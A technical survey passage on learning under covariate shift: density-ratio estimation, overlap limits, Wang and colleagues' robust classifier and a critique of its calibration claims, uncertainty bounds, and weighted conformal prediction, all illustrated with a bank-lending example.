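The most common way to do this is to pool the two sets and train a domain classifier, which predicts which set an input came from. Suppose the bank has 10,000 past borrowers and 5,000 applicants, and that 100 of the borrowers and 1,000 of the applicants have low incomes. A good domain classifier then gives a low-income person a probability of 100/1,100, or 9.1%, of being a past borrower. Bayes' rule converts this into the density ratio:

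r(x) = [P(source|x) / P(target|x)] × (number of target inputs / number of source inputs)

= (0.091 / 0.909) × (5,000 / 10,000) = 0.05

The last factor corrects for the different sizes of the two sets.

Kernel density estimation fits each density separately, by placing a small bump at every data point and adding up the bumps, and then divides one estimate by the other. Where the estimated denominator is close to zero, a small error in it greatly changes the ratio. Feng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*, consider it more efficient to estimate the ratio directly, and according to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, this became the dominant strategy.

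One form of direct fitting looks for the function v that minimises

½ E_src[v(x)²] − E_trg[v(x)]

E_trg[v] equals E_src[w·v], so this objective is half the average squared difference between v and w, minus a constant. The best v is therefore the importance weight w. For low-income people the expression is ½ × 0.01 × v² − 0.2 × v, which is smallest at v = 20. Swapping source and target gives the density ratio, 0.05. *Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses this objective and fits the weights and the regression on separate source data to prove error bounds for both.

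*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* points out that much of the theory assumes the importance weights are either bounded or known exactly. Neither assumption is safe when there are many inputs.

### How the domains become separable

In an earlier example, every feature shifts by 0.3 standard deviations between source and target, and the features are independent. The table gives the exact values for different numbers of features. The domain classifier is the best possible one, and the source and target samples are equally large.

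| Features | Kullback–Leibler divergence (nats) | Accuracy of the domain classifier | Density ratio at the target's centre | Density ratio at the source's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 56% | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 93% | 0.011 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 99.9999% | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

With 1,000 features, the robust classifier gives every label the same probability at a typical target input and puts all the probability on one label at a typical source input. The ratios in the table are exact, so a better estimator wouldn't help.

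Errors in estimating the ratio make the problem worse. Once a classifier separates the two samples perfectly, the data provide little basis for telling a ratio of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that domain classifiers typically estimated the ratio well when the divergence was below about 20 nats, which corresponds to about 440 features in this example. For much larger divergences the estimates were often severely inaccurate, and in a one-dimensional test, exponentially more data reduced the error only linearly. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) uses two normal distributions in 10 dimensions to illustrate the problem. As they move apart, the classifier's loss becomes flatter around its minimum, so very different ratios fit the samples almost equally well.

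A common remedy is to place intermediate distributions between source and target, estimate the ratio for each neighbouring pair and multiply the results. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) describes this as a divide-and-conquer strategy. With 1,000 features the total shift is 9.5 standard deviations, and ten equal steps reduce the divergence between neighbours to 0.45 nats, which makes each ratio much easier to estimate. However, if the resulting ratio is 10⁻²⁰, the robust prediction is still uniform, even when that estimate is accurate.

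### Overlap with many covariates

The same problem arises in causal inference, where researchers compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. In *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) worked out how similar the two groups must be to satisfy a common assumption called strict overlap. It holds if, for some η above zero, everyone's probability of treatment, given their covariates, lies between η and 1 − η. This probability corresponds to the output of a perfect domain classifier.

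If the groups are equally large and η = 0.05, the density ratio must lie between 1/19 and 19 everywhere. Their formulas imply that no domain classifier can be more than 95% accurate and that the divergence can't exceed 2.65 nats. Neither limit grows with the number of covariates, but every informative covariate adds to the divergence. For p independent covariates with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference between the group means can be at most 4.1/√p, which is 0.41 for 100 covariates, 0.13 for 1,000 and 0.04 for 10,000. With many covariates, the groups therefore have to be almost identical in most of them.

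Adding covariates usually makes it more plausible that the data include everything relevant, but it also makes treatment easier to predict, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). If the bank adds loan officers' interview notes to its files, applicants and borrowers with identical files are more likely to have the same default rate. But the notes also make it easier to predict whom the bank accepted, so overlap gets worse.

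Researchers often respond by discarding cases outside the region of overlap. D'Amour and colleagues proved that the share they can keep is at most the error rate of the best domain classifier divided by η. With η = 0.05, they can keep at most 20% of the data if a domain classifier reaches 99% accuracy, and at most 2% if it reaches 99.9%.

Overlap is much easier to satisfy if a short summary of the covariates contains everything that distinguishes the groups. If instead the outcome depends on the covariates only through a summary, the groups need to overlap only in that summary. D'Amour and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to remove information about group membership while keeping what is needed to make the groups comparable. Dropping income from the bank's model would make the two populations look more alike, but it would turn covariate shift into conditional shift.

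Images contain a lot of information about which dataset they came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained networks to tell which of three large web collections an image belonged to. Their standard network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and one with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

Much of this information may be unrelated to what the pictures show. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) found that the collections differ in their typical image resolution, which leaves traces even after resizing. Networks trained only on the distortions that resizing produces identified an image's collection 88% to 89% of the time, slightly more often than networks trained on the photographs themselves. A density ratio from such a network could make a robust classifier uncertain about an image merely because of its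 original resolution.

Pretrained features can reduce this effect, but training them to separate the domains undoes much of the reduction. Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. Grouping its features into three clusters identified the correct collection for 47% of images. A linear classifier on the same frozen features reached 67%, and fine-tuning the network's last stage raised this to 86%.

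### Training the two networks together

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Calibrated Uncertainties for Domain Shift*, brought Liu and Ziebart's classifier to images. Anqi Liu is one of the authors, and the paper went through several versions before its publication in 2023. Earlier versions of the classifier needed a density ratio before training began, whereas this one learns the ratio and the labels together:

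1. A feature network converts an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), and a last layer gives each label y a score θ_y·φ(x).
2. A separate domain network estimates the probabilities τ_s and τ_t that x comes from the source or the target. Each batch contains equally many images from both, so the learned ratio is R(x) = τ_s/τ_t.
3. The model multiplies every label's score by R(x), then exponentiates and normalises the scores to get probabilities.

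The training loss is the sum of two log losses:

E_trg[−log P̂(y|x)] + E_both[−log τ(true domain of x)]

The first term needs target labels, which are unavailable. As in the original method, the gradient for the feature network and last layer replaces the target average with a source average, so labelled source images are enough. The domain network learns from both terms, so it learns to tell the domains apart and also adjusts R(x) to reduce the label loss. In the calibration experiments, the domain network took one training step for every five batches.

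Wang and colleagues also add class regularisation, with a strength ρ between 0 and 1. During training, it changes the true label's score s to (s + ρ)/(1 + ρ), which pulls the score towards 1. With ρ = 1, a score of 4 becomes 2.5 and a score of 0 becomes 0.5. During prediction, the model applies the same formula to all labels, so the added constant cancels and the only effect is to divide every score by 1 + ρ. With ρ = 1, a 98% prediction between two labels falls to 88%.

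### What happens to the guarantee

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the trained weights "lose their original properties as density ratios", although they still reflect the relation between the domains. An earlier draft, *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), warned against using the weights where true density ratios are essential, but the later version omits that warning.

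The draft's own results show that the learned ratios can't be true density ratios. A true density ratio averages at most 1 over the target, whatever features are used. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet collection of photographs, the average learned ratio was about 0.69 with the DenseNet121 network, 2.07 with ResNet50, 1.1 to 2.2 with VGG-19, and 2.6 to 4.1 with AlexNet. The ranges cover groups of images of different difficulty.

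This removes the minimax guarantee. The proof relied on P_trg(x) r(x) equalling P_src(x), which made the loss the same for every labelling that matched the source statistics. Suppose the bank's learned ratio is 0.5 instead of 0.05 for low-income people and correct for everyone else. A model trained on the overall default rate alone then predicts a 23% chance of default for low-income applicants instead of 47%. Its target entropy is 0.38 bits, but its log loss is 0.62 bits if every low-income person defaults and 0.31 bits if none does. With the correct ratio, the loss was 0.41 bits in both cases.

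A designer could try to restore the guarantee by treating R(x) P_trg(x), rescaled to sum to one, as the generalisation distribution. The designer would then have to reweight the source statistics to match it, which again requires the true importance weights.

Class regularisation also breaks an assumption in the derivation, that the predictor's best response to any labelling is to predict that labelling. This holds for ordinary log loss, but class regularisation gives extra weight to the loss on one label. If two labels are equally likely and the loss on the first counts double, the best prediction gives the first label a probability of two thirds rather than one half. The training formula therefore doesn't solve the game that Wang and colleagues set up, even with a perfect density ratio.

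The learned ratio still has a practical advantage because it generally stayed between 0.1 and 10, whereas the true ratios of two separable domains would make predictions uniform. But a ratio of 0.1 still leaves a tenth of the original log-odds, even for an image unlike anything in the source. The method is best understood as a way of adjusting confidence for each image, and its value has to be judged from the experiments.

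### The calibration results

Wang and colleagues measured expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight. On ImageNetV2 they grouped the images by how many human annotators had recognised the correct label, a rough measure of difficulty. Using DenseNet121, they compared their method with ordinary training and with temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one constant.

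| Share of annotators who recognised the label | Ordinary training | Temperature scaling | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 26.9% | 26.2% | 1.29% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 18.2% | 17.5% | 0.36% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 13.4% | 12.8% | 0.12% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6.7% | 6.0% | 0.19% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 3.2% | 2.5% | 0.19% |

The very large apparent improvement in the last column is hard to believe. Four of the five reported errors are below 0.4%, but the test used only half of ImageNetV2, or about 5,000 images. Even if a perfectly calibrated model with 70% accuracy had all 5,000 in a single bin, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Dividing the images into five groups and 15 bins makes the expected gap larger.

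The density ratio can't explain the pattern either. The ordinary model's error was 24 points higher on the hardest images than on the easiest, so a large correction would have to depend on difficulty. But in the draft's results for DenseNet121, the average ratio was nearly the same for the hardest group (0.686) and the easiest (0.693). A constant ratio of 0.69 acts much like temperature scaling with a constant of 1.45, and the temperature-scaling baseline, which used 1.5, lowered the error by less than one point. Most of the reported gain must therefore come from some other part of the training or from the way the errors were calculated.

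Wang and colleagues also remark that their model tends to be underconfident, referring to plots for three other image collections, Office31, Office-Home and VisDA. Calibration error counts underconfidence and overconfidence equally, and if confidence is too low in every bin, the error equals the average shortfall. The ImageNetV2 figures would therefore allow an average shortfall of at most 1.3 points, but they cover different images from the remark, so both findings can be true. On VisDA the draft reports a calibration error of 2.15%, which is compatible with mild but not strong underconfidence.

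In the VisDA comparison, temperature scaling had practically the same calibration error, 2.14%, after using target labels to set its constant. But the draft lists an accuracy of 77.07% for temperature scaling and 55.04% for ordinary training. Dividing all scores by a constant can't change which label scores highest, so either the two accuracies come from different models or one of them is wrong.

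### Using the confidence to choose training labels

The accuracy results depend on confidence through self-training, in which a model labels the target images it is most confident about, adds them to its training data and repeats the process. If the model is overconfident, it trains on its own wrong labels. Wang and colleagues treated each round as a new covariate shift problem, with the newly labelled images as part of the source.

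They tested this on VisDA-2017, where the source data are computer-generated images of 12 kinds of object and the target data are photographs. All the methods compared here used ResNet101, a network from 2015. Their method reached an average accuracy of 83.75%, compared with 81.5% for the best self-training baseline in the published version. Starting from a better model, it reached 85.25%, compared with 84.21% for the closest baseline with the same start. It beat that baseline on eight kinds of object but was 7 points worse on cars. By 2023, two other methods had achieved higher accuracy.

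In the ablations on VisDA, however, the density ratio alone did not improve self-training. Wang and colleagues removed its effect by setting every ratio to 1, and removed class regularisation by setting ρ to 0. They report that either component alone neither harmed nor improved performance, and that only the combination gave the best results. VisDA also departs from pure covariate shift, since the ratio of source to target images ranged from 1.42 for one kind of object to 4.23 for another.

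The gains were larger in semi-supervised learning, where labels are scarce even in the source. Wang and colleagues added their method to FixMatch, which trains a model to give a heavily altered image the same label it confidently gives a lightly altered version. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR10 images and unlabelled STL10 images, accuracy on STL10 rose from 59.61% to 69.38%. With 40,000 labelled handwritten digits and unlabelled photographs of house numbers, accuracy on the house numbers rose from 26.50% to 30.96%, which is still far too low to be useful.

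Part of the STL10 gain may come from the starting model. Wang and colleagues report in their draft that they started their method from models already trained with FixMatch, and that on this task, starting from one trained only on CIFAR10 images improved the final accuracy by about 5 points. With only 40 labelled images, their method scored 92.50% on CIFAR10 itself, compared with 50.98% for plain FixMatch. CIFAR10 is the source, so there is no shift to correct, and such a large difference there also suggests that the starting model mattered.

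### Ratios from pretrained features

More recent work usually estimates the density ratio from the unchanged features of a large pretrained model. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) proposes pretrained image–text models as general-purpose estimators. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate the ratio from raw prompts, so they convert each prompt into a sentence embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and train a domain classifier on the embeddings.

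This makes estimation easier but doesn't solve the overlap problem. The embeddings typically have 384 to 1,024 dimensions, and when the shift is large, the estimated importance weight of a new prompt can far exceed that of any labelled example. Lin and colleagues therefore replace the new prompt's weight with a value calculated from the labelled examples, by default their largest weight.

Meghrazi and Li (2026), in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, asked which features give the most useful weights. They studied classifiers that return a shortlist of labels, and estimated how often the shortlist would miss the true label on the target domain. The estimate is the share of the total importance weight in the labelled source data that falls on missed examples.

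A more accurate set of weights can therefore give a worse estimate. Suppose a shortlist misses 10 of 100 source examples, and the true weights are 2.8 for each miss and 0.8 for each of the others, which makes the target miss rate 28%. If a domain classifier gives each miss a weight of 2.8 but gives half of the other examples 0.3 and half 1.3, the estimate is still 28%. If it gives each miss 2.0 and each of the others 0.89, the mean squared error of the weights is about a third as large, but the estimate falls to 20%. Meghrazi and Li saw this effect in an experiment with a shift towards harder inputs, where calibrating the domain classifier reduced the error of the weights but made the estimated miss rate less accurate.

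They then trained the domain classifier on the image model's label scores, sorted from lowest to highest, instead of on embeddings. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this brought the estimates closer to the true miss rates for both image models they tested. It also improved the estimates on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, but the estimates there still tended to be too low, and a simpler method based on a confidence threshold was more accurate.

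Meghrazi and Li divide the remaining error into two parts. One comes from estimating the ratio of the chosen features imperfectly, and the other from information those features leave out. Sorted scores don't distinguish familiar images from corrupted ones that the model labels with the same confidence, so the estimated error rate is too low if the model is wrong more often on the corrupted images. Even where sorted scores work well for estimating error rates, they are a poor basis for the robust classifier's density ratio. The classifier needs the ratio most for unfamiliar inputs on which an ordinary model would be confident, and a ratio based only on that model's scores doesn't separate these inputs from familiar ones.

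## What the uncertainty figures mean

The robust classifier's main guarantee is that, under certain conditions, its expected log loss on the target domain is no higher than the entropy of its own predictions there. When those conditions hold, a bank with no repayment records for its new applicants can use that entropy as an upper limit on a loss it can't yet measure.

### The entropy bound

*Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction* (Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart, 2015) states this guarantee as a theorem. The theorem assumes that the true P(y|x) satisfies the constraints on the adversary. The adversary could therefore choose the true P(y|x), so the classifier's actual log loss can't exceed its worst-case log loss, which equals its target entropy.

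When the source averages are exact, the actual loss also equals the entropy, but it can be lower when the adversary is allowed a margin for sampling error on each average. If the sampling errors all stay within their margins with at least 95% probability, the bound holds with at least that probability. This probability is over draws of the training sample, not for any one applicant.

In the bank example, the only statistic is a 5% default rate among 10,000 past borrowers. Two standard errors are 0.44 percentage points, so the adversary may choose any rate from 4.56% to 5.44%. It chooses 5.44%, which leaves the most uncertainty, and the target entropy rises from 0.414 to 0.429 bits. If the true rate is 5%, the log loss is still 0.414 bits. With only 100 borrowers and the same density ratio, the margin is 4.4 percentage points and the target entropy is 0.55 bits, while the log loss at a true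 rate of 5% is 0.43 bits. The classifier tends to overestimate its loss more when the sample is smaller.

The margins need to be wider when there are many statistics. In their experiments, Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart based each margin on a 95% confidence interval. Their iris flower dataset has four inputs, which gives 15 first- and second-order statistics. If the sampling errors were independent, all 15 would fall within their margins only 46% of the time. Margins of about three standard errors would raise that to 95%.

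### What the bound leaves open

The bound also requires correct source and target densities. If the estimated source density spreads too far beyond the labelled examples, the classifier is too confident in those regions and the bound may fail. An estimate that stays too close to the examples makes predictions elsewhere needlessly uncertain. If the target density is wrong, the guarantee applies to a population other than the intended one.

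Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart avoided estimating the target density by defining the target as a fixed list of equally weighted inputs. The list included the labelled examples, which keeps the density ratio finite. A bank could do the same with all its past borrowers and current applicants, but the guarantee would cover the average over that list, not next year's applicants.

Even when every assumption holds, the average loss for a particular group can be far above the bound. The classifier predicts a 4.6% chance of default for everyone whose income isn't low, with an entropy of 0.27 bits. Suppose that 5% of these people are under 25 and that 40% of the under-25s default. Their average log loss is 1.8 bits, nearly seven times the stated uncertainty. The overall average can still satisfy the bound, because the bank constrained only the overall default rate.

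A uniform predictor also satisfies the bound, since with two labels its entropy and log loss are both 1 bit. The bank should therefore look at how far the target entropy falls below 1 bit. An entropy of 0.41 bits guarantees that the classifier's log loss is at least 0.59 bits lower than the uniform predictor's.

### Ambiguous evidence and unfamiliar inputs

The log-odds are r(x) times the difference between the two labels' values of θ·f(x,y), so a prediction can be close to fifty-fifty because either r(x) or the difference is small. Suppose one applicant has a typical income, so r is 1, and a mixed credit history, so the difference is 0.2. Another has a very low income, so r is 0.05, and an excellent credit history, so the difference is 4. Both have log-odds of 0.2 and a 55% chance of repaying.

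The bank should respond differently to the two cases. In the first, a new kind of information, such as a record of rent payments, might resolve the doubt, but more records of people with mixed histories will not. In the second, the bank could lend to a few similar people and see whether they repay. Researchers call the first kind of doubt aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. The probability alone doesn't distinguish them, so the bank's software should also report r and the difference in θ·f.

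These two numbers need careful interpretation because r measures how common an input is in the source relative to the target, not how many source examples there are. With 10 million past borrowers, the bank would have 100,000 low-income records and could estimate their default rate very precisely. But r would still be 0.05, and a classifier that used only the overall default rate would still predict 47% for this group. Conversely, r can be high for inputs that are rare in both populations. If people over 90 make up one in 10,000 of both borrowers and applicants, r is 1, so the classifier treats them as familiar even though a bank with 10,000 past borrowers would have only about one such record.

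The difference in θ·f also depends on the chosen statistics. When the bank added a statistic for low-income defaults, training had to raise the difference to about 59 to predict a 5% chance of default for that group. So a small r indicates uncertainty only where no statistic covers the group directly.

### Comparison with human annotators

If the learned ratio reflects unfamiliarity, one might expect it to be lower for images that people find hard. Wang and colleagues tested this on ImageNetV2 with the annotator shares from their calibration test, known as selection frequencies. They report a positive correlation between the ratios and the frequencies. These are the average learned ratios for four networks:

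| Selection frequency | AlexNet | VGG-19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 2.583 | 1.138 | 2.060 | 0.686 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3.326 | 2.206 | 2.064 | 0.693 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3.315 | 1.760 | 2.072 | 0.692 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 3.197 | 1.688 | 2.074 | 0.692 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 4.089 | 1.557 | 2.072 | 0.693 |

The lowest group has the lowest ratio for all four networks, but the ratio doesn't rise steadily after that, and for VGG-19 it falls from the second group onwards. For ResNet50 and DenseNet121, the differences are about 1% or less. If the difference in θ·f is 4, moving from the lowest to the highest DenseNet121 ratio raises the confidence from 94.0% to 94.1%. Retraining had a much larger effect. In a second set of ResNet50 results, from different trained models, the ratios were about 1.80 instead of 2.07.

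The selection frequencies are also noisy. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains that ImageNetV2's frequencies came from about 10 annotators per image. For an image that 70% of people would accept, that gives a standard error of 14 percentage points, enough to put many images in the wrong group. This noise tends to hide a correlation, so the true one may be stronger than it appears in the table.

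But even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the ratio measures unfamiliarity. A low selection frequency usually means that an image is confusing or mislabeled, which is closer to ambiguity than to unfamiliarity. When Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the frequencies with 40 annotators per image, the average was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Images with low frequencies therefore seem to be somewhat more common in the target, and that alone would tend to make a correct density ratio lower for them.

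### Cautious predictions and calibrated predictions

A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The entropy bound doesn't guarantee this, even when the loss and the entropy are equal. The table compares the robust classifier with the flat 5% prediction in the bank example. The calibration error groups applicants with the same prediction into one bin.

| Low-income applicants who default | Robust: log loss (bits) | Robust: calibration error | Flat 5%: log loss (bits) | Flat 5%: calibration error |
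|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.41 | 11% | 1.06 | 18% |
| 5% | 0.41 | 9% | 0.29 | 0% |
| None | 0.41 | 10% | 0.25 | 1% |

The robust classifier's target entropy is 0.41 bits in every row, equal to its log loss, but the classifier is not well calibrated in any row. It would be calibrated only if about 47% of low-income applicants defaulted.

The synthetic example of Liu, Fathony and Ziebart illustrates underconfidence, with a target entropy of 0.93 bits and a log loss of 0.74. A model that always stated 65% confidence and was right 86% of the time would produce the same two numbers. The version with more features still had a gap of 0.2 bits. In a related comparison, the gap narrowed from one kernel to the next, which fits their argument that more constraints tighten the bound.

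Underconfidence can also lead to bad decisions. A bank that lends only when the chance of repayment is above 80% would turn away many good borrowers if its model predicted repayment with 65% confidence but was right 86% of the time. A designer who measures only caution won't notice this problem. For example, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model fails more gently if its predictions have high entropy when they are wrong, but a model that always gives every outcome equal probability gets the highest possible score on that measure.

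Calibration error can mislead in the opposite way. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model that gives every input the overall frequency of each label is perfectly calibrated but gives the user no information about individual cases. Log loss and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) reflect both calibration and how well a model tells cases apart, so an evaluation should report at least one of them alongside the calibration error.

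### What to fall back on

When a model falls back on the uniform distribution for unfamiliar inputs, the probabilities it reports depend on how the designer divided up the labels. If the labels are "default" and "repaid", an unfamiliar loan applicant gets a 50% chance of default. Splitting "repaid" into "repaid on time" and "repaid late" lowers that to 33%, although nothing about the applicant has changed.

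The designer can choose a different fallback, called a base distribution P₀(y|x), by changing the game so that the adversary maximises the classifier's log loss minus that of P₀. The solution is

P̂(y|x) ∝ P₀(y|x) exp(r(x) θ·f(x,y))

which approaches P₀ where the source has few examples. The guarantee changes as well. If the true P(y|x) satisfies the constraints, then

log loss of P̂ ≤ log loss of P₀ − average Kullback–Leibler divergence of P̂ from P₀

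On average, the classifier is never worse than its fallback, even if the fallback is wrong. But the guarantee no longer limits the loss itself, because P₀ may do very badly. With a uniform P₀, it reduces to the entropy bound. In the bank example, with the 5% default rate as the only statistic:

| Fallback chance of default | Prediction for low-income applicants | Log loss if 5% of them default | Log loss if all of them default | Guaranteed gain over the fallback |
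|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (uniform) | 47% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 19% | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.29 | 1.06 | 0 |

A fallback of 5% already matches the only statistic, so training changes nothing and the bank again makes a flat prediction of 5%. A fallback of 20% is sensible if loan officers have good outside evidence, such as another lender's records, that the rate is well below 50%. Without such evidence, the uniform fallback is safer because it is the only one of the three that limits the log loss whatever the low-income applicants do.

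### Other methods under shift

The most common ways to correct a neural network's confidence do not use a density ratio. They also need no inputs from the target, which makes them easier to use than the robust classifier. Temperature scaling normally fits its constant on held-out source data. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points, so its confidence falls where the networks disagree. Bayesian methods average predictions over many plausible parameter settings.

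Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of such methods under shift, using images, text and records of advertising clicks. They distorted the images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply with distortion, and on the advertising data it gave a worse Brier score than no correction at all. Ensembles did best overall, and combining five networks gave most of the benefit. Making a single network larger did not help, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come from size alone. One Bayesian method, variational inference, did best on distorted handwritten digits but was hard to get working on larger problems.

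More recent results also show that ensembles help but don't solve the problem. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), an ensemble had the best calibration of the four methods tested on CIFAR-10. Its calibration error rose from 0.7% on ordinary images to 20.6% on severely corrupted ones, while its accuracy fell from 95% to 58%.

Artificial distortions may not resemble the shifts that occur in practice. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new mammography scanners and different stains on tissue samples. Ensembles of networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were the best calibrated. For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the data used for temperature scaling, equal to about 10% of the original set, improved calibration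 under shift. This worked even for medical scans, probably because it generally lowers confidence. But it often made calibration worse on data without shift and tended to harm ensembles.

Roschewitz and colleagues also tested a method similar to the density ratio, which adjusts each input's temperature according to the input's distance from the training examples in the network's feature space. The method gave substantial gains on mammograms, but it made little difference on many datasets and sometimes made calibration worse. A designer therefore can't reliably use an input's unfamiliarity to decide how much to lower the confidence.

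In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found larger failures on satellite images. They trained simple classifiers on the features of 16 fixed image networks, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images. At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the calibration error at that level was 40.0% before temperature scaling and 40.3% after.

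Ensembles removed only part of the error, and for one network they increased it under the heaviest cloud. This test was narrower than Ovadia and colleagues' because the five members of each ensemble shared the same fixed features and could differ only in the final layer. If cloud distorts those features, every member receives the same distorted input.

A Gaussian process, a Bayesian alternative fitted to the same features, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 3.6% to 10.8%. Like the robust classifier, it gave up some performance on familiar data for protection on unfamiliar data. Lehmann and colleagues also tried withholding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence. The gain in accuracy fell to about zero as the corruption got worse, because the models were often confident when wrong.

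Language models have similar problems. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that commercially available models were overconfident on average. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) tested separate models trained to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. These could improve calibration on the kind of task they were trained on, but not consistently on coding and factual questions.

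None of these evaluations included the robust classifier, so it is unclear how it compares with a good ensemble. In their draft, Wang and colleagues also compared their deep version with variational inference on a network's last layer. This is a weak test, because Ovadia and colleagues had found that this form of variational inference did worse than an uncorrected network on shifted images. Wang and colleagues ruled out ensembles on the grounds that target labels are unavailable, but ensembles don't need them.

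## Prediction sets with coverage guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, attaches a set of possible answers to each prediction without changing the model. The designer chooses the coverage, which is how often the set should contain the true answer, for example 90% of the time. The method works with any model, and a poor model makes the sets larger without reducing their coverage.

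### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the bank predicts its profit on each loan in dollars. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, it would:

1. Train the model on one part of its labelled data.
2. Record the error, |actual − predicted|, for each loan in the other part, the calibration set.
3. Sort the n errors and let q be the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Give each new applicant the interval from q below the prediction to q above it.

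If the applicant comes from the same population as the calibration loans, the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90%. With 99 calibration loans, q is the 90th smallest error.

For classification, the error can be the log loss of a label, and the set contains every label whose log loss is at most q. A set that contains both "default" and "repaid" leaves the outcome undecided.

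### Weighting the calibration errors

Under covariate shift the ranks are no longer equally likely. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, solved this by giving each calibration example a share in proportion to its importance weight. For a new input x, the shares are

p_i = w(x_i) / (Σⱼ w(x_j) + w(x)) for calibration example i

p_new = w(x) / (Σⱼ w(x_j) + w(x)) for the new input itself

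The threshold q is now the smallest value for which the shares of the calibration errors up to q add up to at least 90%. The new input's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite.

If the new loan were mixed in with the calibration loans and we couldn't tell which one it was, the probability that any given loan was the new one would be proportional to its importance weight, because P(y|x) is the same for all of them. The new error therefore falls at or below q with probability at least 90%. The weights only need to be correct up to a constant factor, because any constant cancels when they are divided by their sum.

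Suppose there are 99 calibration loans, each with a weight of 1. If the new applicant also has a weight of 1, every share is 1/100 and q is again the 90th smallest error. If the applicant has a weight of 11, the calibration loans' shares add up to exactly 90%, so q is the largest error. If the applicant has a weight of 12, those shares add up to 99/111, or 89.2%. This is short of 90%, so the interval is infinite.

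In the earlier bank example, low-income applicants have a weight of 20. If the calibration weights average 1, as they do in expectation, these applicants get infinite intervals whenever the calibration set has fewer than 180 loans. Larger shifts need far more data. If the source distribution is N(0,1), the target is N(3,1) and there are 10,000 calibration examples, inputs above about 3.84 get infinite intervals. These inputs make up a fifth of the target population.

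Lin and colleagues cap the weight of a new prompt, which keeps more prediction sets finite. However, the theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues doesn't apply when the prompt's true weight is above the cap.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wings, with five inputs and a target coverage of 90%. They created the shift by resampling the test data and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without shift and 82.2% with it. Under shift, weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights from a domain classifier.

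Estimating the weights was harder with a flexible classifier. In about 2% of cases, a random forest gave a probability of exactly 1 that an input came from the target, which implies an infinite weight, so its probabilities were limited to between 0.01 and 0.99. The intervals based on the random forest were still sometimes much longer than those based on logistic regression, which had the correct form for this shift.

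### What the guarantee covers

The 90% coverage is an average over target inputs. If low-income people make up 20% of applicants, intervals that cover 70% of them and 95% of everyone else meet the guarantee. The bank might prefer 90% coverage at every income, but no method can guarantee this for every possible distribution and still give useful intervals. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that such a method's intervals would have infinite expected length at any input with zero probability of occurring exactly, which includes every value of a continuous variable.

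A compromise is to require average coverage over a neighbourhood of one input. The bank can do this by giving more weight to calibration loans near that input, but it has to choose the input in advance and repeat the calculation for each new one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes later methods that localise the intervals in related ways.

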